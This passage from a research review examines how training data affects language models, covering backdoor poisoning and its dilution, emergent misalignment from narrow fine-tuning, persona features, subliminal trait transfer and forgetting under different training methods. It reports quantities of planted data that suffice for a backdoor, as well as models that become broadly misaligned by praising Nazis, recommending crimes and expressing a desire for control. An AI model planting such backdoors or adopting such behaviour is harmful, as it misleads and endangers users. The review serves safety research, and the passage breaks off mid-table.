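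| Clean examples | Same task (q = 1) | Unrelated task (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 3% |

Replacing all the clean examples with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier trained to mislabel marked digits. Adding unmarked digits of the same kinds raised its error rate on other marked digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

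The number of planted examples still mattered. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 planted ones. Adding more clean data weakened the effect again once the average batch contained fewer than one planted example. This weakening does not always happen, since the backdoor still formed in the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, where most batches contained no planted examples. Clarke and colleagues' regression model does not explain the weakening. It also does not explain why the German answers disappeared in another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, when they replaced AdamW, a version of Adam, with plain gradient descent. They tested only two language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and only in fine-tuning.

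A developer who tests a suspicious dataset on its own may find no effect, even though the same data would have an effect in the full mixture.

### When a rare source is not learned at all

A model can learn almost none of a large collection of separate facts if they make up too small a share of its training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. When biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture, the model recalled almost none of the facts. Above 30%, its recall improved steadily.

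Longer training did not remove this threshold. At a share of 20%, the researchers extended the run to 512 billion tokens. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its recall was still near zero. A model can therefore fail to learn a fact from thousands of repetitions, even though 250 documents are enough to teach another model a backdoor.

Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to the model's limited capacity. Suppose a biography appears once in every million tokens, and storing one bit of it reduces the loss by one bit each time it appears. The average reduction is one millionth of a bit per token. If using that storage for patterns in the web text would reduce the loss by two millionths, the model with the lowest overall loss stores those patterns and ignores the biography. Longer training repeats both sources, so this comparison stays the same. If the biographies' share of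 the data triples, the reduction rises to three millionths and they become worth storing. The biographies all appear equally often, so they all become worth storing at about the same point.

A larger model has already stored the most useful web patterns, so extra capacity reduces its loss on web text by less, and storing the biographies becomes worthwhile at a lower share of the training data. Gu and colleagues found that this threshold share falls as a power law in model size. By the same reasoning, a developer can help a small model memorise more by removing some of the biographies while keeping their total share constant, because each remaining one then appears more often. In Gu and colleagues' tests, models trained this way memorised more biographies in total.

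A backdoor needs far less capacity than a collection of biographies, because all the planted documents teach one association. The models also differed in how much of their capacity was used. Souly and colleagues pretrained theirs on at most about 40 tokens per parameter, whereas the longest run with biographies used more than 7,000. It is unclear whether 250 documents would still be enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining if a small model were close to its capacity.

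### General quality follows a different law

Average performance on clean text responds to dilution in yet another way. Halder and colleagues pretrained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with varying shares of corrupted text. They compared each with a clean model of the same design and training length, and measured damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. For two types of corruption, random text and unexpected changes of language, the results approximately fitted

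damage ≈ C · p^a

where p is the corrupted share and C and a are fitted constants. The exponent a was generally not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training.

Dilution works better when the exponent a is larger. If the corrupted share falls tenfold, the damage falls a hundredfold when a is 2, tenfold when a is 1, and about threefold when a is 0.5. Even when a is 1, reducing the share from 1% to 0.00016% would cut the damage about 6,000-fold, if the law held that far. A planted set of documents can therefore create a backdoor with almost no effect on average quality. When Souly and colleagues compared one backdoored Pythia model with the original on eight standard tests, no score differed by more than one percentage point.

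The square law derived earlier would make a equal to 2, but it depends on clean data diluting the corruption everywhere. Suppose that 1% of examples are corrupted and that a corrupted example on its own causes an error of 1. If the model sees each fact only once, 1% of facts have an error of 1, and the average squared error is 0.01. If it sees each fact 10,000 times, every fact has an error of about 0.01, and the average squared error is 0.0001. The damage grows in proportion to the corrupted share in the first case and with its square in the second.

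Halder and colleagues analysed a regression model that includes both situations. In this model, rare, very large values carry much of the useful information, so limiting their influence protects the model from corrupted data but also discards useful data. The best compromise depends on the share of data that is corrupted, which produces fractional exponents. For one setting of how common large values are, the exponent is 0.5 when data are scarce relative to the number of features and 1 when they are plentiful. The researchers proved these results for the simplified model and confirmed them in simulations.

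For language models, they propose that the length of training sets a similar compromise. Longer training lets the parameters move further along directions in which the loss is nearly flat. This reduces the remaining error on clean data, in proportion to T^(−β) for a training time T, but it also increases the influence of corrupted data, in proportion to p · T^γ. The two are equal when T is proportional to p^(−1/(β+γ)), and squaring either one gives

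damage ∝ p^(2β/(β+γ))

If β is 2 and γ is 1, the exponent is 4/3.

The evidence for this mechanism in language models is limited. Halder and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss in one model with 168 million parameters and found many nearly flat directions, although part of the calculation was numerically unreliable. They also assume that actual training lasts about as long as the balance requires, and they describe the link to language models as a modelling hypothesis.

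A simpler explanation for some of the fitted exponents may be that the test loss still had a slope. In the earlier one-parameter example with such a slope, the damage was 0.1p + p²/2, which grows roughly as p^1.5 near p = 0.2. Halder and colleagues accept that this slope matters, especially in smaller models, but argue that it cannot explain the exponents they found in the larger ones.

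## When does narrow training data change behaviour broadly?

Some narrow datasets affect a model more widely than a backdoor does, changing its answers to ordinary questions on subjects that don't appear in the data.

In 2025 Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and no warning about them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, recommended crimes and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Nature* published the study in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

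### The same code, a different request

To measure the effect, Betley and colleagues had a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. According to Nature Asia's summary of the study (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. That set had only eight questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on a list of 48 questions that Betley and colleagues fixed in advance. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

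*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that helped to locate the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. The insecure code alone therefore could not explain the effect, which seemed to depend on what the answers implied about whoever was giving them.

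Later tests weakened this contrast. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the classroom version, then asked the usual questions in a prompt that also mentioned preparing materials for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never without the added wording. In the same test, GPT-4o gave them only 0.3% of the time. In Nadaf's experiments with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller model, the contrast disappeared. After training on the original insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the classroom version.

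### A character already in the model

The leading explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of speaker, and that fine-tuning on bad answers makes it more likely to imitate a malicious one. A malicious speaker behaves badly on every subject, so the change spreads to all of them.

An invented example shows why a few thousand answers about code could be enough to change a model's behaviour broadly. Suppose the model treats a malicious author as a million times less likely than a helpful one, and each insecure answer is twice as likely to come from the malicious author. After 20 such answers, the odds have doubled 20 times and are about even. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, a helpful author is just as likely to write it, so the odds do not change. Gradient descent does not literally apply this rule, but strengthening the malicious character makes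 all the insecure answers more probable at once, which lowers the loss on the whole dataset.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data. They then tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the internal state or subtracting it. Ten of the features strongly affected misalignment.

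The strongest of the ten features was the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm or satire, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

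Wang and colleagues found further support when they used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers. It became misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number per answer and conveys far less than a written example, so they take the result as a sign that the broad change is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

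Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the same features in four open models, where steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing weights linked to misalignment in one domain, before any fine-tuning, often reduced the misalignment caused by bad data from another domain, while removing random weights did not.

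If narrow training data changes behaviour broadly by changing the model's character, examples that express a character directly should have a larger effect. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared training on answers written in an "evil" character with training on answers that were merely wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the evil answers caused much more misalignment and barely changed MMLU scores, while the wrong answers lowered MMLU scores but caused almost no misalignment.

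### Taking the character out and putting it in

A feature that rises after fine-tuning may have existed beforehand, or the update may have created it as a by-product of many overlapping gradients. Nadaf tested this by extracting the relevant directions before any bad training. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Repeating this over many responses gave a small set of directions, called a subspace, for each of four domains. These subspaces overlapped by 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random subspaces of the same size (four directions out of 5,120).

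Nadaf then intervened in several ways. If the columns of U are the directions of the subspace, removing them from the internal state h means replacing h with

h − U · Uᵀ · h

at the chosen layers, which sets the state's components along those directions to zero and leaves the rest alone. Adding the subspace means shifting h along it by a chosen amount. The results on broad questions were:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
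|---|---|---|
| Removed from the internal state throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Added to the model that had no bad training | Up to 45.4% | None with a random direction of the same size |
| Removed from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without removal |

In the removal experiment, the model trained on bad advice but could not use these directions while processing it. In the addition experiment, misalignment rose with the size of the shift, from 0% to 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. Together, these results are strong evidence that in this model the directions existed before the update and can produce misalignment.

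In the gradient experiment, the internal state could move along the subspace, but the training steps could not change two kinds of weight matrix along it. This restriction made no difference, since a weight change in another direction can still shift the internal state along the subspace once later layers have processed it. The two experiments are not perfectly matched, because the first trained seven kinds of matrix.

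The directions matter more while misalignment forms than afterwards. Removing them from a model that was already misaligned reduced its misaligned answers by only 36%. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the misalignment out of the weights after training, and all three failed.

The removal that worked had a serious drawback, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on. Its score for this fell from 90% to zero. The model may have lost the ability to portray any reckless adviser, not just the tendency to generalise from one. The study also used only one model, with 14 billion parameters.

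One of its measurements also favours the simpler account based on overlapping gradients. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than the first step on the classroom version, but the difference was only about 7% of the push the two steps shared. A step on harmless chat pointed towards those answers even more than the step on insecure code did.

### How much bad data does it take?

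Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, always with 6,000 in total. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples (1,500) were bad. With insecure code, it appeared at 75% (4,500). The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5% (300), when they still found no misalignment with the usual questions. Because the total never changed, the experiment cannot show whether the number or the share of bad examples matters. The poisoning experiments settled that question for simple backdoors.

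The odds example gives one reason to expect a threshold. If each harmless answer lowers the odds that the author is malicious by a fifth, three harmless answers almost cancel one insecure answer, so the odds rise only when insecure answers make up more than about a quarter of the data. However, a model can fit both kinds of answer by learning to behave like a malicious author in some contexts and a helpful one in others.

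Dubiński and colleagues found exactly this when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1 even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt resemble the insecure-code data:

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, with the instruction | GPT-4.1, with the instruction |
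|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained even at a share of 5%. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a question about how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. The context that brings out the bad behaviour works much like a trigger, although nobody designed it as one.

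Very few examples can change behaviour broadly if they share a distinctive format. Dubiński and colleagues describe a dataset that mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers (2.9% of the data) that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer. None of the 90 answers needed to be harmful by itself. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the same format. It also gave misaligned answers to 11% of the usual misalignment test questions in that format.

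Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually increased as models learned the bad examples more thoroughly, as measured by the loss on the training data. No learning-rate schedule they tried produced a model that learned the bad data as well as the others but stayed clearly better aligned on other subjects.

### Spreading the bad data over more subjects

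If a malicious character causes the broad change in behaviour, bad examples from several domains should be stronger evidence for that character than the same amount from one domain. Nadaf tested this with a fixed budget of 230,447 tokens, measuring the average log-probability of a set of misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. Training on bad data from four domains together raised this average by 128.2, compared with 115.6 when he trained on each domain separately and added up the weight changes.

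Variety alone accounts for most of the increase, since harmless data from four domains raised the same measure by 115.2. The advantage of joint training also depends on the measure, because the probability of well-behaved answers rose too. When Nadaf measured the gap between bad and good answers instead, joint training had less effect than adding up the separate changes. Of the answers the model actually wrote, 26.9% were misaligned after training on four domains, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one, a difference that could be due to chance. Training on a mixture of just code and financial advice produced 41.0%. Spreading bad data across domains clearly did not dilute its effect in this model, but the evidence that it strengthens the effect is weak.

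### How much good data reverses it?

A small amount of good data can suppress the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure answers and fine-tuned it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, or 140 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, though the paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

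This rapid return resembles the recovery tests for forgotten facts and suggests that the first update suppressed the model's normal behaviour without erasing it. The misaligned behaviour may likewise survive the repair. Models repaired with unrelated health advice still wrote insecure code more often than models repaired with secure code, so the health advice had mainly stopped the misalignment from spreading to other subjects.

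Dubiński and colleagues tested how much misalignment remained after further training on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. After all 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When it was told to answer as a Python string, the rate was about ten times as high but still only 0.41%, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The further training therefore removed nearly all of the misalignment here, and it removed more than mixing in good data from the start had in tests with the same instruction.

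A developer can also try to prevent the effect with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour unsurprising, such as one telling the model that it is a malicious assistant. In the odds example, the instruction explains the insecure code, so the code is weaker evidence about its author. This reduces misalignment on ordinary prompts, but Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained this way could still give misaligned answers when a similar-looking instruction told it that it was an honest, direct assistant.

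### How general is the effect?

Rates of emergent misalignment vary too much between studies for a single figure to represent them. Su and colleagues saw almost none after training Qwen2.5-14B on incorrect advice, while Nadaf measured 27.7% in the same model, though with different data and a narrower definition of misalignment.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a more uniform comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets with the same settings and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

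shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 50% to 70% counts as 0.4, because it uses up 40% of the room for getting worse. Averaged over all datasets, the results were:

| Model | All behaviours | Deception only | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
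| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

A model's size did not predict how much it changed. The two newest models changed least, but Qwen3.8-27B may have changed little because of its unusual design, which meant LoRA reached the attention weights of only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral's high score may partly reflect a general loss of ability. The researchers trained each combination only once, so small differences between models mean little.

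Scores on the original study's eight questions correlated fairly well with the overall size of the change (rank correlation 0.84), but often did not show which behaviours had changed. Averaged over the eight models, training on the insecure-code dataset produced a score of zero on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

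Insecure code seems to be a weak cause of misalignment in smaller models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the original result in GPT-4o but found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, those with 235 and 671 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code reduced alignment in all four of the large models it tested, including two with 235 and 397 billion parameters. These results do not conflict with the eight-model comparison, because its largest model had only 70 billion. Bad advice affects small models more readily than insecure code does, and its effects are also different. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful recommendations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) likewise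 found that the advice datasets grouped together, far from insecure code.

Within a single model, the effect of new data varies between questions and depends partly on how the model already represented each question. Zhang and colleagues predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between questions from the model's internal activity on each question before the bad training began.

### Harmless data and weakened refusals

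Training can also weaken a model's refusals without giving it a malicious character. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples makes a model comply with requests it used to refuse, and that harmless data can cause some of the same damage. Gradient overlap is a likely reason. A typical instruction dataset contains thousands of answers that fulfil requests and few or no refusals, so every step makes compliance more probable. In a later experiment by Zheng and colleagues, ten examples removed a model's refusals and ten more restored them.

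Since 2025 the evidence on harmless data has been mixed. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps on ordinary datasets written by people. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, and even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the lowest-rated ones. By contrast, Domingues and colleagues compared fine-tuning on different answers to the same prompts and found that good answers caused almost no harmful shift. Their good answers came from matched control datasets and they trained lightly, with one epoch of LoRA, so the result may not hold for every harmless dataset.

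This loss of safety training may contribute to emergent misalignment, but it does not explain why the models move towards a malicious character. Some findings count against the idea that the update simply erases the safety training and exposes the pretrained model underneath. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad advice made a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with the pretrained models they came from and found only a weak correlation (about 0.3) between their scores on individual questions. Domingues and colleagues found that refusals became rarer in four models and more common in three.

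### Traits passed through unrelated data

Training data can change a model's behaviour even when, unlike bad advice, the data look entirely innocent. Cloud and colleagues described a case of this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a student model on the remaining numbers. The student acquired the preference when it and the teacher started as the same model, but not when they had different initial weights.

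The researchers proved a theorem that explains why shared weights help. Suppose that both models start with parameters θ₀ and that fine-tuning moves the teacher by a small amount d. The teacher's outputs on the training inputs then change by about J·d, where J lists how fast each output changes with each parameter. The student takes one gradient step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. With squared error as the loss, its parameters change by

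Δθ = η · Jᵀ · J · d

and the overlap of this change with the teacher's is

d · Δθ = η · |J · d|²

A square is never negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or not at all if the outputs carry no information about d. If d was a step that lowered the loss for preferring the animal, the student's step lowers that loss too, even if the training inputs have nothing to do with animals. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reaches the same result using the table of gradient overlaps.

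A model with two parameters, a and b, illustrates this. Its preference for the animal is a, its output on number prompts is 0.3a + b, and both parameters start at zero. Fine-tuning raises the teacher's a to 1, so its number output becomes 0.3. A student trained by gradient descent to match this output ends at a = 0.083 and b = 0.275. It reproduces the numbers exactly and acquires about 8% of the teacher's preference. If the student instead has a different internal arrangement, with number output −0.3a + b, matching the same output moves its a to −0.083, which slightly lowers its preference for the animal.

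The theorem covers only a small step near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem gives no guarantee for a whole training run, especially once the teacher has moved far from that point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) measured the overlap throughout training in a small image classifier and found that it stayed weakly positive and contributed to the transfer.

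Researchers disagree about whether shared weights are necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they are, and points out that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the effect. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weaker transfer without them. They used versions of Pythia-160M that differed in their random weights before pretraining, in the order of their pretraining data, or in both. For each student, they measured how much more probable the teacher's favourite animal became than in control students trained on unbiased numbers:

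| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 |

The theorem requires the transfer to start from identical parameters, and only the pairs in the top row do. The gains for the other pairs are small, and smaller still when the runs that did not beat the controls are included. But far more runs succeeded than chance would produce, and the strongest transfer between models that differed in both respects was 61 points.

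Part of the signal was how often the biased teacher began a sequence with each number. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training sequences with a random one, keeping only these frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between identical models in Pythia, and 5% to 36% in four larger OLMo models. Earlier work had found that shuffling destroys the effect, but it used instruction-tuned models.

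A student may also acquire a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a preference for one of 30 colours and tested the students on all 30. Transfer was strong among similar colours, and sometimes stronger for a neighbouring colour than for the teacher's own. Testing students only for the teacher's trait would miss this transfer to similar traits.

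## Which ways of training leave old behaviour most intact?

A developer who trains a model further chooses whether to use written answers or scored samples, whether to mix in old data, and how high to set the learning rate. These choices are hard to compare fairly, because a model that has learned little of a new task has usually forgotten little as well.

Shenfeld and colleagues dealt with this by comparing reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning at equal scores on the new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. As in their comparison of model sizes, they tested older abilities on unrelated benchmarks and kept only the runs with the best trade-offs between those abilities and the new task. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

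Reinforcement learning improved the model on the new task while hardly changing its scores on old tasks, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores. The drop was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with a sharp loss. A robot-control model with 7 billion parameters showed the same contrast when researchers trained it to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

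Reinforcement learning takes more compute than supervised fine-tuning. In the language-model runs, the model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, whereas supervised fine-tuning used one written answer. Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score answers, and it can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 64 samples contains a correct answer less than 1% of the time.

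### The nearest correct answer

Many tasks have more than one correct answer, and the training method affects which of them the model comes to prefer. Suppose that a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and wrong answers the remaining 0.2. A reward for correctness treats both correct answers alike, so the model can satisfy it by dropping the wrong answers and rescaling the other two to 0.625 and 0.375. Written examples that contain only the second answer push its probability towards 1. Weighted by the new model's probabilities, the divergences from the original are

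KL(new‖old) = 0.625 · ln(0.625/0.5) + 0.375 · ln(0.375/0.3) = 0.22

for the rescaled answers, and

KL(new‖old) = 1 · ln(1/0.3) = 1.20

for the second answer alone. Both new models are always correct, but the second has moved much further.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that rescaling gives the always-correct distribution with the lowest KL(new‖old). They also prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest correct solution the model can represent. Neural networks do not meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem explains a tendency but does not guarantee the outcome of a particular run.

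To predict forgetting, they used the opposite direction, KL(old‖new), which weights each answer by the old model's probability. This is infinite for both new models in the example, because neither ever gives the wrong answers that the old model sometimes gave. If both new models keep a 1% chance of a wrong answer, the values become finite:

| New model | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answers | KL(new‖old) | KL(old‖new) |
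|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Trained on the second answer | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1.09 | 2.20 |

The two directions give different numbers but rank the models in the same order.

### Does divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the predictor on a small network that first learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many solutions were correct. Each method produced about 500 models, including those saved partway through training.

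KL(old‖new), measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing (R² = 0.96), and KL(new‖old) accounted for 93%. The total change in the weights accounted for only 34%, or 58% when changes to parameters important for the old task were counted more heavily. In the language models, KL(old‖new) accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

If divergence from the original model matters more than the training method, supervised fine-tuning on suitable answers should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. The digit task allowed a direct test, because it was possible to calculate the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on these "oracle" labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning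 also matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. The oracle test is strong evidence for the small network, but nobody can calculate such labels for open-ended text.

The predictor is convenient because it needs no old data. But it measures changes on new prompts, while forgetting happens on old ones, so it works only to the extent that behaviour on both changes together. Shenfeld and colleagues write that they do not know what mechanism connects the two changes.

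### Own answers or wrong answers?

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in at least two ways. The model trains on its own answers, and it also learns from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by training on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Uses wrong answers | Uses only correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
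| Answers from elsewhere | SimPO | Supervised fine-tuning |

GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's score with the average score of the model's answers to the same prompt. 1–0 Reinforce trains only on the model's correct answers. It preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Training on the model's own answers therefore helped preserve old abilities, and using wrong answers made little difference.

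Shenfeld and colleagues present this as evidence against *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), to which they attribute the view that wrong answers explain the gap. A later version of that paper instead emphasises how GRPO weights answers. An answer's weight is its score minus the group average, divided by the spread of scores. If all the sampled answers are right, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the prompt causes no update. Supervised fine-tuning changes the parameters at every example, including those the model already answers correctly.

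The four-method experiment does not rule out this explanation. 1–0 Reinforce also makes no update when every answer is wrong. When every answer is right, its updates cancel on average, because the model samples answers according to its probabilities.

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images as well as text, on seven tasks in turn. By the end, accuracy had fallen an average of 10.4 points from its best level with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points with GRPO. Removing GRPO's penalty on divergence barely changed final accuracy, but training became unstable and the researchers had to restart it several times.

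This comparison is less controlled than Shenfeld and colleagues' because supervised fine-tuning used ten times GRPO's learning rate. Supervised fine-tuning also learned some tasks much better, reaching 62.2% on questions about medical images, for example, compared with 41.3% for GRPO. The gap in forgetting therefore can't be attributed to the type of training alone.

### Harder tests in 2026

Reinforcement learning can also forget a great deal. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, point out that Lai and colleagues used datasets released two to seven years before the model. The model may have seen similar material in pretraining, which would make those tasks easier to retain. They instead chose five tasks released between May and October 2025, including navigation, geometry and financial charts, and trained Qwen3-VL-4B on them in turn:

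| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a divergence penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |

GSPO, a reinforcement learning method, taught the model more than supervised fine-tuning did and caused less forgetting. The model's average on 11 other benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 50.9 with GSPO and to 44.9 with supervised fine-tuning. These results support reinforcement learning as the better choice here, but not the stronger claim that it naturally prevents forgetting.

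Luo and colleagues argue that the usual divergence penalty fails because it measures changes on prompts from the new task. They prove a limit that uses old prompts instead:

fall in old score ≤ B · √(H · KL / 2)

Here B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and KL is the average KL(old‖new) per token on text the old model would write in response to old prompts. With scores from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token limits the fall in score to 0.1. At 0.01 per token the limit is 1, the whole range of scores, so it guarantees nothing. Low divergence on new prompts gives no similar guarantee unless those prompts are sufficiently like the old ones.

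*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, another 2026 paper, also bounds forgetting by the divergence on old prompts, but uses KL(new‖old). For a small update, this is nearly equal to KL(old‖new).

Theoretical comparisons can also make reinforcement learning look safer than it is. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) compares objectives that represent reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, and finds that the reinforcement learning objective barely disturbs old behaviour when old and new behaviour are well separated. But the target for reinforcement learning explicitly includes the old behaviour, while the target for supervised fine-tuning contains only the new. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that the result of a comparison like this depends on the targets as well as the training objectives.

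### When there is nothing to score

A news article has no reward attached, so reinforcement learning does not directly apply to learning from it. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained four models on 5,000 invented news passages that changed facts about the world. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

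| Method | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 |
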